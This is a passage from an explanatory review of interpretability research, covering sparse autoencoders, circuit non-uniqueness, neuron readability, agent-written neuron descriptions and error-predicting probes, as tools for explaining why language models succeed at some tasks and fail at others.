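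The features in the random and trained networks still differed. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few words, such as "small", which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good description score is not enough evidence of a learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

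A random-network control shows whether training added something, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses what was added. The account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is less open to this objection than a result from probes alone, because suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer roughly as researchers would expect if the account were right, whereas a random network has no correct answer to disrupt.

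But a successful intervention doesn't prove that the researchers have found the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting directions. They used the features to edit facts, for example to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and a normal one 0.72. Scores fell to about 0.6 when the directions were fixed, so learning the directions helps. But with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some combination will often produce the desired edit.

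### Several explanations that fit equally well

A finding can pass all of these controls and still be one of many that fit. Méloux and colleagues give a small example. A network has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = *X*, B = *X*, output = A OR B

To test a circuit, researchers often set everything outside it to zero and check whether the answers stay the same. They can also force a unit to a chosen value and compare how the circuit and the whole network respond. Two inputs and five settings (nothing forced, unit A forced to 0 or 1, unit B forced to 0 or 1) give ten cases to compare.

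| Circuit | Output for *X* = 0 | Output for *X* = 1 | Output for *X* = 0 with A forced to 1 | Wrong answers in ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Without the forced settings, three circuits are perfect. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small and both misdescribe the network. "A alone" implies that the network would fail on *X* = 1 if A broke, but B would take over. The forced settings rule out both A alone and B alone.

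Méloux and colleagues use such cases to argue that explaining a network is a problem of statistical estimation. Researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations they are considering and how they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation is then

error = average over the questions of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

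For B alone, the error is 0 without forcing and 2/10 over all ten cases. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one with the lowest error. If several are tied, researchers should report all of them. If even the lowest error is high, none of the explanations considered is adequate. This method requires researchers to state rival explanations in advance, and the true one may not be among them.

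In a slightly larger network, interventions did not leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

(*X*₁ OR *X*₂) AND NOT (*X*₁ AND *X*₂)

(*X*₁ AND NOT *X*₂) OR (*X*₂ AND NOT *X*₁)

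Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. For example, when both inputs are 1, "*X*₁ OR *X*₂" in the first method is 1, while both bracketed steps in the second are 0.

The network was small enough for the researchers to check every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

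Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but has also learned far more tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment how many interpretations would fit one of its skills.

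Some direct evidence comes from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found one circuit for choosing the right name, then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, but only 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero.

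Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but their own results complicate that conclusion. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained 93% of the second circuit. What a circuit can do therefore depends on what else is switched off, and setting most of a model to zero puts it in a state that never occurs when it processes text normally.

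Lists of features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared.

One remedy is to compare a circuit with random ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that starts by assuming the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits. If so, the circuit would beat three random circuits in a row less than once in 1,000 tries. The test can expose a worthless circuit, but both GPT-2 circuits would presumably pass.

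Another remedy is to repeat the search with different prompts and settings and report how much the result varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the circuit found depends on the method as well as the model, and that researchers seldom report this uncertainty. However, repeating the search won't reveal a consistent bias in the method, because the result will be wrong in the same way each time.

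More varied interventions would rule out more explanations, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the remaining explanations in a large model. An explanation needn't be unique as long as it makes correct predictions, but non-uniqueness becomes a problem when two explanations imply different changes to improve a weak skill.

### What the features leave out

Features reproduce only part of a model's activity. Researchers usually measure how much the features capture by explained variance, which is 100% for a perfect copy and 0% for a copy no better than the average activity. Korznikov and colleagues tested this measure on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly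 all the recovered features were among the most common.

Even a nearly perfect score can hide a large gap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of that variance lay along a single direction, which the autoencoders reproduced almost exactly. If this direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance, then

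unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − *w*)

In Qwen, *w* was about 99.9%, so the small overall error corresponded to 33% of everything outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%. Sending the dominant direction around the autoencoder reduced the error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

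A direction with little variance may still matter a great deal, so researchers also replace the model's activity with the reconstruction and see how much worse it predicts text. They often report

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "zeros" means setting the activity to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.3 and zeros raise it to 12. The loss recovered is 9.7/10, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But an increase of 0.3 is larger than the whole fall in OpenAI's loss, measured on its own code, from GPT-3.5 to the model that began to produce new mathematics.

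*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) therefore proposes judging a reconstruction by how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss. With a reconstruction of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. This measures the damage better, but it still averages over all text, so it doesn't show which skills got worse.

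The missing part affects the model's predictions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided it into a part that a linear formula could predict from the activity and a remainder. Both contributed to the increase in loss, roughly in proportion to their size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that much of the missing part consists of ordinary features that the autoencoder failed to learn, and trains autoencoders on text from a single domain to capture more of them. The corrections in attribution graphs show where something is missing but don't identify it.

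### Errors in comparisons between tasks

To explain why a model does one task better than another, researchers need to analyse both, and errors in either analysis can look like a difference between the tasks. Autoencoders' tendency to recover common features is especially misleading. Even if a model represents a common task and a rare one equally well, an autoencoder may find clear features for the common task and miss those for the rare one. A researcher might then conclude that the model represents rare tasks poorly, as theories based on task frequency predict. Using a separate autoencoder for each domain might reduce this bias, but it would make comparison harder, because the lists of features would differ even if the model represented both domains equally well.

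The choice of prompts can also affect whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined tasks such as addition and continuing repeated sequences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, but a circuit found on only one of them was not faithful to both. Analysing the tasks separately therefore suggests two mechanisms, while analysing them together suggests one. Neither result establishes how many mechanisms the model uses, since the circuit from the mixture might contain two separate circuits.

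Low overlap is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues found that circuits for the text and picture versions of a task shared 18% of their parts. But the two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for a single task shared only 4.1% of their connections. That is an extreme case, because Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with little in common. A fair comparison would measure how much circuits for the same task overlap when researchers repeat the search. Swapping parts between circuits, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues also did, is a better test of whether the mechanisms differ.

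Comparing two results also increases random error. If two independent results have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of their difference is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). Suppose an intervention fixes 40% of a model's mistakes on one task and 30% on another, each with a standard error of 4 points. Each result looks precise on its own, but the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

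Researchers could test a method of comparison on pairs of tasks that a model does equally well. If the method finds differences between those tasks as large as those between a strong skill and a weak one, the differences don't explain the gap in performance. If it doesn't find such large differences, researchers could change the suspected part of the model and see whether the weak skill improves more than it does after random changes of the same size.

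## Tools needed to explain a whole capability profile

Comparing two tasks reliably is already hard, and a capability profile covers thousands. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. Several teams have studied how language models add two small numbers, but none has used the mechanism to forecast which sums a model will get wrong. Interpretability researchers count two broader kinds of forecast among their open problems: what a model will do in untested situations, and which skills will appear as training continues.

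To explain a whole capability profile, a method would have to be efficient enough to use on many tasks and produce results that can be compared across tasks.

### Models with mostly zero weights

One approach is to train models to be easier to understand. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse models trained at OpenAI, in which most weights are zero. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

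The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks that each had two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the model held at its average activity. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right continuation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

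The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is active at either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections, including those outside the circuit, so a researcher might have found it by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. That would be much harder for a circuit that counts brackets, because its parts have about 1,500 connections.

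Finding these small circuits takes a lot of computation and researcher time. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also spent about one day of a researcher's work on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take one researcher about four working years, not including the time needed to compare them.

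Sparse models could still help explain dense ones if the two work in similar ways. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

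Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models mostly have trouble predicting the same tokens. This is encouraging, because a sparse model with a completely different profile would be a poor substitute for a dense one. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of model use the same circuits, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

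### Whether ordinary neurons are readable

Sparse models would be unnecessary if the neurons of dense models were already easy to understand. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most of them are. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, calls his argument a working hypothesis. He helped find some of the early evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, but now thinks he misread it.

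Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools. He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If language models behave the same way, a small model might fail a task because it lumps together things the task requires it to tell apart.

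A neuron in a language model has two "poles", one for positive activity and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed each new function from an earlier one. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

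That example also shows why the 90% is hard to interpret. Someone who knows how the neuron developed can count "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job, but someone who sees only the finished neuron might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and how much weak activity is included.

Other studies support part of his case without relying on his count. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features, and introduces a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two topics that seem unrelated, the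 password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a model might use too many of them at once for anyone to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

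A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The table gives the number needed for a single token in the smallest and largest dense model of each family.

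| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma were as hard to understand as the hardest ones in Cammarata's audit, over 8,000 of the neurons it needs for each token would still be unexplained. A single skill may involve far fewer. Feucht and colleagues found that just 28 neurons accounted for most of one layer's contribution to adding two numbers.

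The average loss is also a poor guide to what the weaker neurons do. A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 can disappear while the average loss rises by only 0.00045. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, which is enough to hide the loss of more than 100 such skills. To explain a capability profile with this method, researchers would have to measure the damage on each task separately.

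### Agents that write and test descriptions

No team of people could describe hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers are giving the work to AI agents. Tigges and colleagues' agents experiment on a neuron and write a short description of what it does. Another model then receives only the description. In one test, it predicts whether a passage will activate the neuron, and it was 95% accurate when the non-activating passages were random text. In another, it writes text to activate the neuron, and it produced passages that did this more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

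A third test measures how well the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The researchers switch the neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replace its activity with values the other model guessed from the description. When the neurons were strongly active, the guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

The 95% is high partly because random text is easy to rule out. A description such as "baseball" could pass even if the neuron were also active for cricket. Heap and colleagues also got good scores on such tests from networks with random weights, so high scores can be misleading. The replacement test is harder to pass with a superficial description, because the guessed values have to restore the model's own predictions.

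Simpler methods of description still do poorly on some dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a small model in which only the most active neurons can pass on a signal. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, then predicted which of 20 new passages would activate each one. It was right 86.6% of the time. This was 43% better than for a dense model with the same loss, which implies a score of about 61% for the dense model, where guessing gives 50%. The low score could mean that the dense model's neurons are tangled or that the method is too crude to describe them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the trouble to describing a neuron in a single pass, and uses several agents to describe neurons that respond to more than one concept.

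An accurate list of neurons would still not explain a skill. Agents would also have to find which neurons produce a particular answer, perhaps with a tracing method such as Arora and colleagues', and then predict how the answer changes when those neurons change. They could repeat this on thousands of tasks, but so many tests could produce false positives like those in the dead-salmon study. An agent that tries many circuits and reports the best one needs the same statistical corrections and random-network controls as a person.

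### Comparing two models

Researchers can narrow the search for a skill's cause by comparing two models that differ in few ways. If only one has the skill, the cause must lie in one of those differences. Crosscoders can make this comparison using a shared list of features for both models, much as they do for several checkpoints of one model.

Neurons allow a more direct comparison if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because each neuron then has an obvious counterpart. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used this method on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models do worse than the originals on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most methods of making a model forget appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So the low scores seem to reflect a limit on the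 models' performance rather than their competence, which nobody could have known from the scores alone.

The method is harder to apply to models from different companies, because their neurons have no natural counterparts. It also explains why one model does better than another at a task, but not why a single model does better at one task than another. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a way to make neuron readings comparable between checkpoints and between models with the same design. Researchers would measure every neuron on the same stated set of inputs, in the same unit, and report the smallest difference the measurement can detect. This is close to the common unit needed to compare tasks, but it measures how a model responds to a concept, and a model that uses the same concept in two tasks may still do better at one of them.

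### Signals that an answer will be wrong

A model's internal activity might show that an answer will be wrong even if nobody can explain why. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activity after it had read the question but before it began to answer. In open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also worked on other factual questions. They outperformed both predictors that could not see inside the model and the model's own statements of confidence, but they were less successful on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

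One possible reason is that the probes detect whether a subject is familiar, as some of Claude's features do. Familiarity would help predict whether a model can recall where a footballer was born, but it wouldn't help much with a sum, since a model can recognise both numbers and still add them incorrectly. Current models may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a signal from before the first token is likely to miss later mistakes.

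A probe that predicts a model's errors takes little compute, but researchers have to train it on questions the model has already answered. It also doesn't identify the cause of an error. To explain the error, researchers would have to find out what the probe's signal represents and show that changing the signal, or whatever produces it, changes the answer.

### Models with public data and checkpoints

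All these tools examine what a model computes, but a full explanation would also include how training produced those computations. Outsiders can study both only in models whose makers publish the training data and checkpoints as well as the weights, such as OLMo and Pythia. With these models, researchers can estimate how often a task occurs in the data, trace answers to training documents and find out when during training a circuit formed.

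Researchers can also change the training data and train the model again. Suppose a model does poorly at telling left from right, and they suspect that examples are too rare in the data. They could add more, predict which circuit should form and how much the score should rise, and check that unrelated skills stay the same. Huang and colleagues came closest when they mixed invented tasks into OLMo's training text. Nobody has yet traced a natural skill from its examples in the data to its circuit and then to the score.

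The cost of repeated training limits such experiments to fairly small models. Those models can't produce new mathematics, so studying them reveals little about why the best models are so good at it. They do make elementary mistakes, but not necessarily for the same reasons as the best models do.

### Predicting failures before testing

The decisive test of these tools would be to predict from a model's internals which tasks it will fail, and to record those predictions before anyone tries the tasks on it. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of a baseline method that doesn't use the internals. Without that comparison, researchers could succeed just by predicting that long sums and obscure facts are hard. ADeLe is an obvious choice of baseline, since it predicts results from the demands of each question.

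Sets of near-identical questions, such as those in *Humanity's First Exam*, would make the test especially informative, because ADeLe can't predict which of four variants a model will fail. Random guessing would pick the right variant a quarter of the time. But different models tended to fail the same variant, so a fair baseline should also use other models' results.

Predicting behaviour in advance was one of the original aims of the field. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, quotes a 2021 paper on the hope of anticipating safety problems in models that did not yet exist. Descriptions that predict when a neuron will be active are a step towards this, but they do not yet predict whether the model will succeed.

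Gao and colleagues made a small prediction of the right kind. One of their tasks is to close a list in Python with one bracket if it is a simple list, or with two if the code is inside a nested list. The circuit they found doesn't really count brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, which gives roughly

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

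A second attention head then checks whether the signal is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has a signal of 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets has a signal of 0.2, so the model closes it with two.

This method should fail in predictable ways. If a nested list with two opening brackets runs to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly use one bracket. If a comment before a simple list contains a stray opening bracket, the signal could rise to 0.17, for example with two opening brackets in 12 tokens, and the model should wrongly use two. Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure. They had found the circuit in a sparse model, but dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

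They did not compare these predictions with ones based on behaviour alone. Someone who had never seen the circuit might also guess that longer lists are harder, but if they relied only on length, they would expect more errors on both nested and simple lists. The circuit implies that only nested lists should cause trouble. As a list gets longer, the signal falls, which pushes the model towards a single bracket, and that is wrong for nested lists but right for simple ones.

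Gao and colleagues predicted failures from a mechanism but did not compare their predictions with a rival method's. Cencerrado and colleagues made that kind of comparison and beat the rival methods, but without identifying a mechanism. No known study has done both for a wide range of tasks in a large model. The bracket task is also much simpler than counting mugs in a picture, and the researchers could work out the threshold's effects because they understood almost the whole circuit.

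### Whether a full explanation is possible

Researchers disagree about whether these tools will ever be enough to explain a whole model. Cammarata is optimistic because he thinks a network's own neurons and circuits are the units researchers need, so they can use ordinary experiments and have agents run them at large scale. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

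The figures of 90% and 0.01% conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job, while Hilton's figure concerns how the whole model works. Someone could know nearly every word in a physics textbook and still not be able to follow the physics. How neurons work together on a task matters most for explaining uneven skill, and the readability of single neurons is only indirect evidence about that.

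Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped treating full reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. The team was disappointed by the progress so far, and simple probes had detected harmful requests better than methods based on sparse autoencoders. It decided to start from practical problems and judge methods by measurable progress on them. By this standard, a probe that reliably detects wrong answers is a success even if nobody knows how it works. Such a probe could make a model with uneven abilities safer to use without explaining why those abilities are uneven.

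Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a language model can't be fully explained. Cheng takes a full explanation to be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input. Any such set is equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program common in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists and that the valuable capabilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

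The argument depends on using "expert system" in two senses. A full explanation would be an expert system in the broad sense of any set of readable rules. But history shows only that the programs people built were weak, and a full explanation needn't resemble them. Those programs contained only what specialists could put into words and engineers had time to write down, so their failure is poor evidence about rules that researchers, or AI agents, might extract from a trained network. Nanda and colleagues extracted such a rule from the small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, and no specialist had given the network that rule.

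Cheng anticipates part of this objection and argues that the obstacle is the structure of the knowledge, not the amount. Cheng's example is a cook in an ancient Chinese text who carves an ox perfectly. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on how hard he has pressed. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules can't express quantities that all depend on each other continuously.

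Equations often can, though. Each planet's motion depends on the positions of all the others, yet Newton's law of gravity fits on one line. Cheng replies that formulas are also discrete tools and only approximate the world. But an approximation may be enough to explain uneven skill if its errors are smaller than the difference in performance between the tasks. The difficulty with a language model may be that a good enough approximation is too long for anyone to understand. That would be a serious obstacle, but the failure of expert systems doesn't show that it can't be overcome.

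People can test an explanation without understanding how its author arrived at it. This answers Cheng's further objection that a more powerful AI could not do the explaining because someone would then have to explain that AI. The people who maintain Lean, for example, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and their check did not depend on how Claude had arrived at it. Researchers could similarly test an agent's account of a circuit by checking whether it predicts failures that nobody has seen yet, although a successful prediction is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

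Even a sound version of the argument would show only that rules can't cover everything a model does, not that every valuable skill lies beyond them. Cheng accepts that researchers can find local causes, and a contrastive explanation needs only those. To explain why a model miscounts the mugs in one picture but counts them correctly in its twin, researchers have to find where the two computations diverge. They don't need a rule for everything else the model can do.
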